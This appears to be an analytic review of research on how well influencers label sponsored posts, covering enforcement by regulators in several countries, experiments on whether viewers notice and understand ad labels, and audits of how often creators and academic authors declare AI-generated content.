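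Suppose 100 unlabelled posts look like product recommendations, but 20 are genuine and 80 are ads. Viewers give each one a 20% chance of being genuine. If likes are proportional to trust, and a post that viewers were sure was genuine would get 100, each of these posts gets 20. A rule then forces half of the ads to carry labels. Of the 60 posts still unlabelled, 20 are genuine, so viewers now give each one a one-in-three chance of being genuine, and each hidden ad gets about 33 likes. The labelled ads get none, so the average across all 80 ads falls from 20 likes to about 17, which makes sponsoring less attractive.

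With proportional engagement, this happens whatever numbers one chooses, because the extra trust never fully makes up for the exposed ads. For advertising to increase, engagement has to rise more steeply than trust, which the model also allows. Suppose likes depend on the square of trust, because people rarely bother with a post they half suspect. Each ad then gets 4 likes before the rule. Afterwards each hidden ad gets 11, and the average over all 80 ads is 5.6, so the return on sponsoring rises by about 40%. If the influencer did not change the number of ads, the return would stay above its original level until the rule exposed about 94% of them, then fall below that level and approach zero as enforcement neared completion.

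The German data partly support the model. Ershov and Mitchell checked whether likes on hidden ads rose relative to likes on ordinary posts. All eight of their estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and three were close to zero. When they compared individual posts and accounted for each influencer's popularity, likes on ordinary posts fell slightly while likes on hidden ads stayed the same, so hidden ads gained only in relative terms. In the simple version of the model, by contrast, viewers trust every kind of unlabelled post a little more.

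The extra ads could have other explanations. Mitchell speculates that advertisers who get less engagement from each ad may buy more of them. The draft also discusses a model by Fainmesser and Galeotti, in which labels let followers skip ads easily. Followers then have less reason to leave an influencer who posts many ads, so influencers post more.

Mitchell's preferred remedy is to make the disclosure rules voluntary. Established brands could opt in so that viewers would not suspect their unpaid mentions, while others could avoid penalties by declaring that they do not follow the rules. He says nobody has studied this in practice.

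### Clearer rules

The first German fines came less than a year after the rules were clarified, which makes it hard to tell whether the fines or the clarification mattered. Elsewhere, regulators have often clarified the rules with much less enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidance on social media advertising in December 2015 and more explicit instructions in 2017 and 2019.

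Disclosure on Twitter improved slowly. In the study by Ershov and colleagues, the average brand's disclosure rate for sponsored posts more than tripled between 2014 and 2021, from 1.6% to just 5.6%. It changed by only 0.2 percentage points in the year after the 2015 guidance. The largest one-year rise, 1.2 points, came in 2020, soon after the FTC told influencers to put the label at the start of a post. But the study has no comparison group of brands that the guidance did not cover, and disclosure might have risen anyway as the industry became more professional.

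The response to the 2019 instruction about placement is more informative, because the instruction asked for something specific that researchers could see. Only nine brands, 3.4% of the sample, clearly followed it. At those nine, the undisclosed share of sponsored posts also fell by about 39 percentage points more than at other brands. The researchers selected these brands for having followed the instruction, so the 39 points do not measure the guidance's effect on a typical brand. The drop does suggest that a brand can change its influencers' behaviour quickly once it decides to.

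Spain's experience looks more encouraging. In July 2022 a new law explicitly required influencers with significant income to distinguish advertising from their other content. *Is this an ad?* (Gil Muñana and Sáez-Linero, 2023) examined 903 Instagram posts in which 40 Spanish influencers mentioned a brand between February 2022 and March 2023. The share with no ad label fell from 87% before the law to 62% after it.

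A drop of 25 points is large, but the study's percentages imply that only 93 of the 903 posts predate the law, or about two per influencer. The study had no comparison group, and some of the posts were probably unpaid recommendations that needed no label. Most of the improvement came from words in the caption, which the influencers usually put at the end. Use of Instagram's more visible "paid partnership" tag on its own rose by only two points. The law required a clear distinction but didn't specify a label, and the influencers used 47 different terms.

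France went further in June 2023, passing the first law in Europe written specifically for influencers. Its effect on disclosure is unclear. In ARPP's figures, small creators left far fewer sponsored posts unidentified in 2025 than in 2023, but those figures probably miss many hidden ads. ARPP introduced its more thorough AI search only after the law had passed, so that method has no figure from before the law. The French consumer authority's checks are targeted, so they can't show the overall change either.

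### Warning letters

In April 2017, the FTC sent more than 90 letters to influencers and marketers, reminding them to disclose their paid endorsements. It was the first time FTC staff had contacted influencers directly. The letters followed petitions from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which then checked whether the letters had worked.

Between 1 May and 12 June, Public Citizen tracked the Instagram accounts of 46 influencers who had received a letter. According to its *Investigation Shows That FTC’s Reminder Letters Are Ineffective at Disclosing Paid Posts*, 327 of the influencers' 412 ads (79%) did not meet the FTC's standards, and only one of the influencers who posted ads complied every time. The letters clearly did not make their recipients comply within a few weeks, but they may still have had some effect. If the same influencers had been breaking the rules in 95% of their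 ads before April, 79% would be a real improvement. Without an earlier count for the same people, the title's word "ineffective" is too strong.

In September 2017 the FTC wrote again to 21 of the influencers, this time citing specific posts. It also asked about their links to certain companies, according to *TINA.org Files FTC Complaint Against Instagram Influencers* (2019), a statement from an advertising watchdog. These letters were a more serious threat than a general reminder, yet TINA.org found that 20 of the 21 were still breaking the rules. Its page *Social Media Influencers* lists more than 1,400 examples, promoting over 500 companies.

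TINA.org's test was strict, however. TINA.org collected posts from May 2017 to December 2018, so some predate the second letter, and it did not report how many ads the same influencers had labelled properly. It also counted posts that relied on Instagram's own disclosure tool as failures, so an influencer who used that tool on every ad would have failed, even though most people would say she had tried to comply.

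The influencers learned from the letters that the FTC was reading their posts, but also that it apparently did nothing when they ignored it. In March 2019, TINA.org could point to no public follow-up by the agency in the 18 months since the second batch. The apparent lack of consequences may explain why so many recipients carried on.

### Monitoring and naming offenders

The UK's ASA has put more sustained pressure on individual influencers. On the 122 Instagram accounts it checked in both 2021 and 2024, the share of ads with adequate disclosure rose from 35% to 49%. The ASA partly credits its own monitoring and enforcement for the rise.

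That is plausible, but the ASA acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. Its staff did the earlier monitoring by hand, whereas an AI system captured and sorted the content in 2024. The mix of content also changed. The 2021 exercise covered about 24,000 Instagram Stories, which disappear after a day. The 2024 exercise captured only about 8,000 Stories from these accounts, along with several hundred permanent posts and Reels.

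Another problem is that the original 122 accounts had attracted complaints, so the ASA may have checked some of them when they were disclosing less than usual. Those accounts would probably have improved without any action. The ASA had no random sample in 2021, so nobody can tell whether other British influencers improved just as much.

The ASA has public penalties for influencers who keep breaking the rules after repeated contact. It lists them on a web page of non-compliant influencers. It also runs ads on the platforms to warn each influencer's likely followers that they may be seeing undisclosed advertising. An influencer who ignores a private letter may care much more about a warning to her audience, or about brands finding her on the list.

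The ASA describes these penalties but does not measure their effects. It found that accounts with recent complaints or sanctions disclosed less often than a random sample, but this does not show that sanctions fail. Those accounts came to its attention because they were hiding ads, and the group includes influencers who had only attracted a complaint as well as those the ASA had penalised. Naming influencers is a reasonable idea, but its effect has not been measured. A useful test would follow the listed influencers before and after they were named, and compare them with similar offenders who were not listed.

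### Lawsuits and fines

American influencers have had little reason to fear a fine. The FTC brought its first case against individual influencers in September 2017. Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell had promoted a gambling website, CSGO Lotto, to their gaming audiences without mentioning that they owned it. According to the FTC (2017), they had also paid other influencers thousands of dollars to promote the site without requiring them to disclose the payments. The FTC settled the case with an order that requires clear disclosure in future.

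The FTC had already named Cassell in a 2015 complaint against Machinima, a gaming video company. It alleged that he had received $30,000 for two video reviews of the Xbox One without disclosing the payment, but it did not sue him then. One influencer's history proves little, but his gives some reason to doubt that mild enforcement deters nondisclosure.

Brands have faced somewhat more pressure. In 2020 the FTC obtained a $15.2 million judgment against Teami, a tea and skincare company, based on about five years of sales. Manatt's *FTC Settles With Tea/Skincare Marketer, Sends Warning Letters to Influencers* explains that Teami could not afford this, so the FTC agreed to suspend the judgment once the company had paid $1 million. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten influencers who had promoted the tea. Ershov and colleagues note that $1 million is small compared with celebrity rates of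 around $250,000 per post. Other brands, including Lord & Taylor and Warner Bros., settled without paying anything, and the FTC has not fined any influencers.

Weak penalties matter less if offenders are almost certain to get caught, but that isn't the case in the United States either. The FTC learns about hidden ads mainly through consumer complaints, which tend to concern famous people. A less popular influencer who doesn't disclose an ad is therefore unlikely to be caught.

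Germany's rules are fairly similar, but private parties enforce them, as Radtke points out in a comparison of the two countries. Enforcement therefore does not depend on one agency's budget. An association called the Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb sent influencers cease-and-desist letters, arguing that any link or brand tag required an ad label whether or not anyone had paid for it. Courts disagreed widely about this, according to Medienanstalt NRW, the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia.

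Leaving posts unlabelled also carried a financial risk. In June 2017 a fitness YouTuber was fined more than 10,000 euros for one unlabelled video. The same year, a court in Hagen fined a fashion influencer and ordered her to label her paid posts. The brand was liable as well as the influencer. Some of the measured rise in German disclosure may therefore come from cautious influencers labelling unpaid posts.

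Comparing Germany with the Netherlands helps separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the rules. Both countries apply the same EU law on unfair commercial practices, but Dutch courts had not yet ruled on influencer marketing under it when Bertaglia and colleagues compared them. The estimated disclosure rate was 78% in Germany and 7% in the Netherlands. By October 2018, labelled ads made up 35% of all posts by the German influencers, far more than in any other country in the study.

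Enforcement is the obvious explanation for such a gap between neighbours with much the same law, but it may not be the only one. Some German influencers were already labelling ads in 2012, long before the crackdown. Bertaglia and colleagues also mention differences in access to legal advice and in market maturity.

In Germany, disclosure levelled off only around late 2017, several months after the first fines, according to Ershov and Mitchell. Influencers may have been reacting to the fines, or slowly absorbing the guidance from the previous autumn. The case for fines rests on the contrast with the United States, where regulators issued guidance and letters but did not fine influencers, and disclosure improved only slightly. Even under Germany's stricter regime, roughly half of the sponsored posts in Ershov and Mitchell's data still had no disclosure.

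## Do viewers notice and understand ad labels?

An ad label informs viewers only if they see it, understand that the brand gave the creator something, and take this into account when they judge the recommendation. Some viewers don't get through each step. In a large 2025 UK test, adding a clear label to an influencer's ad made only about 8 more viewers in every 100 sure that it was an ad.

The research agency MTM ran this test for the ASA, which published the results as *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025). In July 2025, 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 watched mock Instagram and TikTok feeds scroll past. They pressed a button to say whether each post was definitely an ad, maybe an ad or not an ad. Each feed contained one real influencer ad among brand ads, unpaid reviews and ordinary posts.

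MTM made eight versions of each of eight influencer ads, identical except for the label. Each participant saw four of the ads, each with a different label. On average, 54% of the people who responded to an influencer ad said it was definitely an ad, and another 19% said "maybe". For ads directly from brands, 74% said "definitely".

The table compares the labels. In the last two rows, each baseline is the average result for the four ads on its platform.

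| Label | Platform | "Definitely an ad" | Same ads, no label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AD" at the start of the caption | Both | 57% | 49% | +8 |
| "Paid partnership" platform tag | Both | 57% | 49% | +8 |
| Brand's account name | Both | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| "#ad" within the caption | Both | 55% | 49% | +6 |
| "#thanks" | Both | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| "#gifted" | Both | 48% | 49% | −1 |
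| "Commission paid" platform tag | TikTok | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Joint post by brand and influencer | Instagram | 44% | 38% | +6 |

Compared with the same ads unlabelled, "Commission paid" improved recognition about as much as "AD" did. It had the highest recognition rate, 70%, but it appeared only on the TikTok ads, which people recognised more often even without a label. "#gifted" was the weakest label, and people recognised ads carrying it no more often than unlabelled ones.

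The labels mattered more for some ads than for others. "AD" didn't help viewers recognise a haircare ad for Boots, in which the influencer named the products and held them up to the camera. Without a label, 82% of viewers were sure it was an ad, compared with 80% with "AD". For a set of holiday pictures featuring Gap clothes, only 29% were sure without a label, compared with 31% with "AD" and 46% with the "Paid partnership" tag.

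The averages in the table are more reliable than the results for single ads, because only 100 to 137 people saw each version of an ad. A difference of less than about 13 points between two versions could easily be chance. The ASA also reports gains of 4 to 20 points from the best label for each ad, but picking the best of seven small groups exaggerates the benefit.

Many people overestimated how easy it is to recognise influencer ads. About half (52%) agreed that they tend to be as easy to recognise as ads directly from brands, although the test found a 20-point gap. Around three in five people under 45 agreed, compared with 37% of those aged 45 to 64. These are group figures, so they don't show that the most confident individuals made the most mistakes.

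### Seeing the label

Eye tracking suggests that many people never look at the label. *Understanding which cues people use to identify influencer marketing on Instagram* (Boerman and Müller, 2022) reports an April 2019 study in which 67 Instagram users, mostly students, watched a video of a feed with 50 posts. Half of the posts were ads, and each post stayed on screen for three seconds. When "#ad" came at the start of the caption, 63% of participants never looked at it.

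Participants looked at "#ad" for an average of 58 milliseconds when it came at the start of a caption and 34 milliseconds when it came at the end. They looked at the "Paid partnership" tag above the picture for 236 milliseconds. Some of that difference may be because the tag has more words to read, but its position probably helps too. They looked slightly longer, for 261 milliseconds, at a tag inside the picture that named the brand.

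However, readers can be more likely to notice a label lower on the page than one at the top. In 2015, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested labels on ads styled as news articles. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the article, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle. Readers may start at the headline and skip what is above it, whereas a label in the middle interrupts the text they are reading.

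This suggests that influencers should put the label where people are already looking, which on Instagram and TikTok usually means the picture or video. If "#ad" is in the middle of a caption, Instagram may hide it behind "more". The British public seems to agree. When asked where a label works best, 56% put "in the content itself" among their top three choices and 53% chose the very beginning of the caption. Only 15% chose the part of the caption that viewers have to tap to see. MTM kept all its labels visible without a tap, so its test doesn't measure how many people miss hidden ones.

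Long descriptions can hide even a clear label. In 2018, Mathur and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,791 Americans, who watched a YouTube video or looked at a Pinterest pin and then saw its written description. The description had no disclosure, a short one such as "Affiliate link", or a full sentence explaining that the creator received a commission on sales. The researchers then asked participants how likely it was that the creator had a relationship with the seller.

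On Pinterest, about 60% of participants thought a relationship was likely with no disclosure, compared with nearly 75% with a full explanation. On YouTube, none of the disclosures made a detectable difference, even at the top of the description. The researchers suspect this was because YouTube descriptions are longer, typically 14 lines in their data compared with one on Pinterest.

### Understanding it

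Mathur and colleagues also tested understanding by showing participants the disclosure on its own and asking them to explain it. They accepted any answer that recognised a partnership or an ad. About 95% of participants understood the full explanation on both YouTube and Pinterest, but only 65% understood the short "affiliate links" disclosure on YouTube and 50% on Pinterest. Influencers who use this marketing term therefore fail to inform up to half of their audience, even when everyone notices the disclosure.

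More people than expected, about 85%, understood from "Shop using these links to support the channel" that the creator benefited, perhaps because "support" is an ordinary word.

Plain wording also helped in Wojdynski and Evans' experiments, where readers were seven times more likely to recognise an article as advertising if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used phrases such as "brand voice" or "presented by". Every version in the first experiment had a label, but only 17 of the 242 readers (7%) recognised the article as advertising.

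The word "ad" is clearer to some age groups than to others. When MTM asked people to rank labels by clarity, only 15% of those aged 45 to 64 put "Ad" or "#ad" in their top three, compared with about a third of younger people. "Paid partnership" came first in every age group. The ASA suggests that older viewers want to know exactly what the influencer received, and 70% of all respondents said labels should be clearer about this.

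Viewers can also recognise an ad without realising that the influencer was paid, and so miss the influencer's reason to be biased. Across all versions of the Boots ad, 83% of viewers said it was definitely an ad. But when MTM asked what the influencer had received, only 41% said money and 26% said something free from the brand.

### Changing one's judgement

A disclosure that viewers understand can change what they think of the creator's motives. In the Pinterest experiment, about 75% of participants who saw no disclosure thought the creator moderately or strongly favoured the product, compared with about 50% of those who saw the full explanation. The explanation evidently led participants to treat some of the enthusiasm as salesmanship.

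Viewers' opinion of the product did not measurably change, and on YouTube the disclosures did not change their opinion of the creator either. A viewer might reasonably decide that a creator is biased and still like the product. But if disclosure is meant to make people more careful about what they buy, this experiment provides little evidence that it works.

In Wojdynski and Evans's article experiments, by contrast, readers who recognised the advertising generally thought less of the brand and the publisher. Readers may be less forgiving when an ad imitates journalism than when a Pinterest user recommends a product.

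### How many ad views leave the viewer informed?

Suppose people see influencers' ads 1,000 times, and labelled and unlabelled ads are equally popular. If 57% of the ads have an adequate label, as the ASA estimated for the UK, 570 of these views include one. If the label is "#ad" at the start of the caption, and viewers notice it as often as the participants in Boerman and Müller's study, they see it in about 213 views. If 95% of them understand it, the label informs the viewer in about 202 views:

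0.57 × 0.37 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

Viewers notice and understand the label in roughly a fifth of ad views. This estimate assumes that 95% of those who notice the label understand it, which is generous because the figure comes from a full-sentence explanation rather than a hashtag. If only 50% understand it, as with "Affiliate link" on Pinterest, the estimate drops to 11%.

This calculation is only a rough illustration because it combines data on British ads, students in an Amsterdam laboratory and American online workers. If every influencer used the same easily missed "#ad", the share of informed views would rise from 20% to 35%. If disclosure stayed at 57% but 90% of viewers noticed the label, as they did when it appeared in the middle of an article, the share would reach 49%. Making labels more noticeable could therefore matter more than getting the remaining influencers to add them, although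 no label on Instagram or TikTok has been shown to be noticed that often.

Influencers can easily improve their labels by using a plain word such as "ad" instead of "gifted" or "affiliate", and by putting it at the start of the caption rather than the end. The platform's "Paid partnership" tag is probably the best single choice, because it uses ordinary words and always appears in the same prominent place. But it did no better than "AD" on average in MTM's test, so choosing between these two matters less than avoiding the vague labels.

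The 20% also includes viewers who would have recognised the ad anyway. MTM's results better show how much labels add. If 57% of ads have a clear label and the rest have none, about 54% of viewers will be sure they are seeing an ad. Labelling every ad would raise this only to 57%.

The true benefit could be larger. MTM asked people to look for ads, which probably made them more suspicious of unlabelled posts than usual. Influencers may also be more likely to leave the label off when an ad resembles a personal post, and those are the ads viewers most need help recognising. But the true benefit could also be smaller, because people who are looking for ads may pay more attention to labels.

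### Do regular viewers need labels at all?

Viewers may already recognize influencer ads without labels, which could explain why labels have a small effect. Even without a label, 49% of MTM's participants were sure that an influencer ad was an ad, and another 21% said "maybe". When Boerman and Müller later tested their participants on pictures with the captions and labels removed, they identified 68% of the ads and mistook only 17% of the ordinary posts for ads.

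People also recognize ads by clues other than the label. In MTM's test, 66% were sure they were seeing an ad when the influencer said the brand's name aloud, compared with 47% when the influencer didn't. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) describes interviews with 152 Instagram users who had just scrolled through a feed containing ads. They mentioned how clearly the picture showed the product (178 times) more often than the disclosure (95), brand logos used as profile pictures (81), or buttons such as "shop now" (77). But those ads came from brands' own accounts, and an influencer's post often has neither a brand's profile picture nor a button.

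When Ershov and colleagues showed active Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure hashtags removed, 34% could not correctly identify them as sponsored. The influencers had originally disclosed these ads, so undisclosed ads may be even harder to recognise.

Knowing the influencer helps a little. MTM found the largest differences for three of its eight ads, where people familiar with the influencer were 6 to 11 points more likely to be sure they were seeing an ad. One was a Gymshark post by the fitness influencer Matt Does Fitness, which 52% of people who knew of him recognised as an ad, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Nearly half of the people who knew of him were still unsure or wrong. Feeds also show people many creators they don't follow, so regular viewers are only part of the audience.

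The bigger problem is that viewers also suspect unpaid posts. In MTM's test, 51% said unpaid reviews were definitely ads, slightly more than the 49% who said so about unlabelled influencer ads. Sixty-two percent mistook one unpaid TikTok review of several products for an ad. The test included only four reviews, so the exact comparison is uncertain, but viewers seem to have reacted to someone praising a product, whether or not the praise was paid for.

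This also explains why Boerman and Müller's participants seemed so much better at the task. Most of the ordinary posts in their feed were easy to tell from ads, but 60% of participants mistook one of an influencer on a bench, with the Nike logo visible on his shoes, for an ad. In its own summary, *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026), the ASA calls labels a "backstop" for when the content leaves viewers unsure. Product recommendations are the hardest of these cases because paid and unpaid ones can look and sound exactly the same.

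## How often do creators declare AI content?

Creators declared about 42% of their AI-generated posts in the largest count that separates their own declarations from labels applied by the platform. The count covers TikTok accounts that publish little except AI videos, so it is a poor guide to ordinary users. Realistic fakes about subjects like war and politics seem to be labeled less often, and it is usually unclear whether the creator or the platform applied the label.

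Most of the evidence comes from four audits. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, published two of them, both by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025). *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* examined search results on TikTok and Instagram, and *Agentic AI Accounts* followed accounts that mass-produce AI videos. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis by Kuipers (2025), looked at videos with AI hashtags. Rijsbosch and colleagues sampled posts on four platforms in August 2026.

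| Source | Collected | What the researchers counted | Share with a label or disclosure | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI content in TikTok search results | 42% on 16 June, 59% on 26 June (captions count) | Creators applied all but one of the official labels |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | 13 AI posts in Instagram search results | 23% | Not reported |
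| Kuipers | First half of 2025 | Videos with AI hashtags | YouTube Shorts 52%, TikTok 38% | Mostly creators |
| Stanusch and colleagues | August–September 2025 | About 25,000 TikTok posts by AI-only accounts | 43% (captions count) | Creators' labels 30%, captions 12%, TikTok 1% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky topics, four platforms | 33% | Unknown |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts, four platforms | 58% (watermarks count) | Unknown |

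### Accounts that publish only AI videos

AI Forensics monitored 354 TikTok accounts for a month from 13 August 2025. Their operators use generative tools to mass-produce videos, hoping that a few go viral. The accounts had more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views in total. If an account posts only AI videos, there is little doubt that any given video is AI-generated, so the researchers did not have to judge each post separately.

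Creators declared AI content in 42% of the posts. They put TikTok's AI label on 30%, and on another 12% they mentioned AI only in the caption or hashtags, which TikTok also accepts as disclosure. TikTok itself labelled 1.4%, and most of the rest had no disclosure.

Creators left roughly 14,600 posts undeclared, and TikTok labelled 347 of them, or about 2%, so a creator who didn't declare AI content in 2025 had little reason to expect an automatic label.

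Stanusch and colleagues found that 229 creators declared some of their posts, 112 declared none and 38 declared all. Those who declared some evidently knew about the label, so ignorance of it cannot explain all the undeclared posts. Carelessness might, especially when software does much of the work. Some creators may also have been experimenting, since a few removed their AI hashtags for a day and then restored them. Most of the accounts that mentioned AI in captions did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers could see it, which suggests they weren't trying to hide it.

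The 42% may understate how often creators followed TikTok's rules. TikTok requires a declaration only for realistic content, and some of these accounts specialised in cartoon animals or talking food. Creators may have skipped the label mainly on those videos. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers found the accounts by training a new TikTok profile in Italy to favour AI videos, and its recommendations leaned heavily towards sexualised images of women.

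### AI videos in search results

The June 2025 audit came closer to what an ordinary user might see. Stanusch and colleagues searched for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, from new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two annotators judged the top 30 results for each search without seeing any labels or hashtags. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery.

According to the audit's summary, around half of this content had a label or caption disclosure, which is probably slightly too high. The text gives the undisclosed share as 58% on 16 June and 41% on 26 June. The second figure implies that 59% was disclosed, but the country figures for that date are 62% in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland. These could average 59% only if nearly all the AI videos came from Spain, and Poland had the most. Weighting the countries by their number of AI results gives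 about 41% disclosed, so the text looks to have reported the disclosed share as the undisclosed one. If so, creators disclosed just over 40% on both dates, much the same as the mass-producing accounts did later that summer. The similarity is not very surprising, because such accounts had posted more than 80% of the AI videos in the search results.

On Instagram, three of the 13 AI posts (23%) had a label. One more labelled post would have raised the rate to 31%, so the figure is very rough. Some of the unlabelled posts may have been still images, which Instagram does not ask creators to declare.

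One Instagram video that clearly needed a label showed invented street interviews with Iranians. The caption began with "EXCLUSIVE" and had "#ai" further down, where viewers would see it only if they expanded the text. The creator could claim to have disclosed using AI, but many viewers would have missed the hashtag.

A YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions published another video and declared it as AI. Someone then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without a label.

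TikTok creators were much less likely to disclose AI when they mixed it with ordinary footage. Of these mixed videos, 17% had a label or disclosure, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI. Some creators may not think that partial use counts. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator of finance content who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, and who had not declared these edits because they seemed minor. This is only one person, and the mixed TikTok videos often used AI more heavily, for instance by splicing AI scenes into stock footage. Still, a mixed video leaves its creator more room to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

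### Deepfakes on risky topics

Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for the content that EU law treats as most important to label. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using 15 keywords for risky topics, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five about AI, such as "madewithai". They annotated 500 of the posts, applying the EU's definition of a deepfake from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills.

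The study identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the posts on risky topics. Of those 43, only 14 (33%) had an AI label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The abstract describes these labels as applied by platforms, but the count also included labels that creators requested.

Captions show more directly what the creators chose to reveal. Only one of the 43 deepfakes had a caption that mentioned AI, though some of the other creators may have used the platform's labelling tool instead.

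The 33% does not measure compliance with the AI Act. More than two-fifths of the posts in the full collection were published before July 2026, when the Act's labelling duty did not yet apply, and many of the creators may have been private individuals, whom the Act exempts.

The audit's higher figure, 58%, covers all 141 posts that the annotators judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, including obviously unreal ones. It also counts visible marks inside the picture, which are not necessarily declarations. On 14 posts, the only such mark was a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which Google's generator had added and many viewers would not recognise.

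### A share of labels is not a declaration rate

Creators applied 42% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. These percentages leave out every AI post that has no label, so they don't measure how often creators declare AI content.

Suppose there are 100 AI posts and 58 have a label. If creators applied 40% of the labels, they visibly declared about 23 of the 100 posts:

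0.58 × 0.40 ≈ 0.23

If 58% of AI posts carry a label or watermark, and creators applied 40% of those, then creators declared about 23 of every 100 AI posts. The platforms labelled another 35, and 42 have neither a label nor a watermark. This is only an illustration, because the 58% comes from annotated AI posts on four platforms and the 40% from labelled posts on two. For deepfakes on risky topics, the 58% falls to 33%, which would give about 13 declared posts in 100, assuming creators applied the same share of those labels.

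Creators' share of labels can also fall sharply without any change in their behaviour. If creators declare 30 of every 100 AI posts and the platform finds and labels only one of the other 70, creators account for 97% of the labels. If the platform's detection improves and it labels 45 of the 70, creators' share drops to 40%, even though they still declare 30.

On TikTok, creators applied 96% of the official AI labels in the 2025 study of mass-producing accounts, and 37% a year later in the sample collected by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The two samples are very different, but the most likely reason for such a large drop is that TikTok had begun to detect much more AI content itself. The drop is not evidence that creators became less honest.

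Automatic labels can make creators seem less willing to declare AI content than they are. Someone who expects the platform to recognise the file may not bother to tick the box. On Instagram, the researchers also couldn't tell when a post had been both declared and detected. The 23 in the example above therefore counts only visible declarations, and the number of creators willing to declare could be higher.

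Platforms could show how often creators declare AI content by publishing how they answer the AI question at upload, along with an estimate of how much AI content the platforms host. So far they have released little more than totals. TikTok, for example, has announced that 1.3 billion posts carry AI labels, but calculating a rate would also require the number of unlabelled AI posts.

### Who declares

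AI posts that are already described as AI-made are the most likely to have a label. Among the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with AI keywords, 74% on Instagram and 50% on TikTok had a label. For posts on risky topics, the figures were 19% and 11%. YouTube and X had lower rates but the same pattern.

Much of that gap arises because a search for "war" or "police" returns a lot of real footage, which needs no label. In the annotated sample, deepfakes were about three times as common among the AI-keyword posts as among the others. But in the full collection, labels were about five times as common among the AI-keyword posts, which suggests that the amount of AI content doesn't explain the whole gap. The annotated posts also support this, since labels or visible marks appeared on 20% to 50% of the AI content and deepfakes on risky topics, depending on the platform, and generally on a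 much larger share of those found with AI keywords.

A creator who writes "#madewithai" is often looking for people who enjoy AI videos, so a label does little harm. But a creator who passes off a synthetic explosion as news would undermine the deception by declaring it. If that is the main reason for the difference, self-declaration works best on videos where viewers need it least. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out other possible reasons, including that AI keywords might help platforms detect the content and that creators who use them may be less inclined to strip out provenance signals.

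Even creators who disclose AI use in a caption don't always add a label. Among videos with AI hashtags, Kuipers found labels on only 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos. Some of the unlabelled videos may merely have discussed AI. Others probably came from creators who thought the hashtag was enough, and TikTok's rules do allow a hashtag in place of a label.

Creators seem to declare AI content least often in misleading posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study by Chrysidis and others of posts on X that had attracted community notes, which are corrections written by users. About 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated material, but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in the caption. Posts get these notes because somebody objected to them, so the sample includes many creators who had not been candid. The figures still give some idea of how rarely creators declare AI content that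 other users feel they have to correct.

### Scientists and their AI declarations

Scientific papers are a useful comparison because any disclosure of AI use comes from the author rather than a platform. Most leading journals allow authors to use AI for writing and editing if they disclose it. Researchers can compare these disclosures with estimates of AI use based on the papers' text.

Creators can declare much less AI use than their work suggests. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, declared help from AI with the writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but the wording of papers suggested about 40 times as much use, which implies that roughly 17% showed signs of AI.

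This ratio may overstate how much AI use authors concealed. He and Bu looked for declarations in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for a separate statement before the references. Their method also estimates AI use across a large group of papers and cannot distinguish light editing from paragraphs that a chatbot wrote. Some authors may reasonably have thought they didn't need to declare using AI to correct their grammar.

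Journal policies seem to have made little difference to how often authors declared AI use. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure, and two-thirds of the papers with a declaration appeared in these journals. If journals with a policy also published about 70% of all the papers, their authors were no more likely to declare AI use than authors in other journals. However, many policies were new and papers take months to publish, so He and Bu may have measured too early to see an effect.

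Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as containing AI text, and only six of these (3.1%) had a declaration of AI use. Some of the flags were probably false positives, since the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before AI writing tools became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, the declaration rate among the correctly flagged ones would still be only about 5%.

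Cancer researchers declared AI use more often. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector found AI text in 23% of the 2024 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. The detector flagged only about 0.2% of abstracts written before ChatGPT, so few of the 2024 results are likely to be false positives. The journals require authors to declare AI use when they submit a manuscript, but fewer than 25% did so, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

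In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors declared AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if every declaration belonged to a flagged manuscript, authors declared at most a quarter of those flagged. That is far higher than 3%, perhaps because these authors were telling the journal and not yet their readers.

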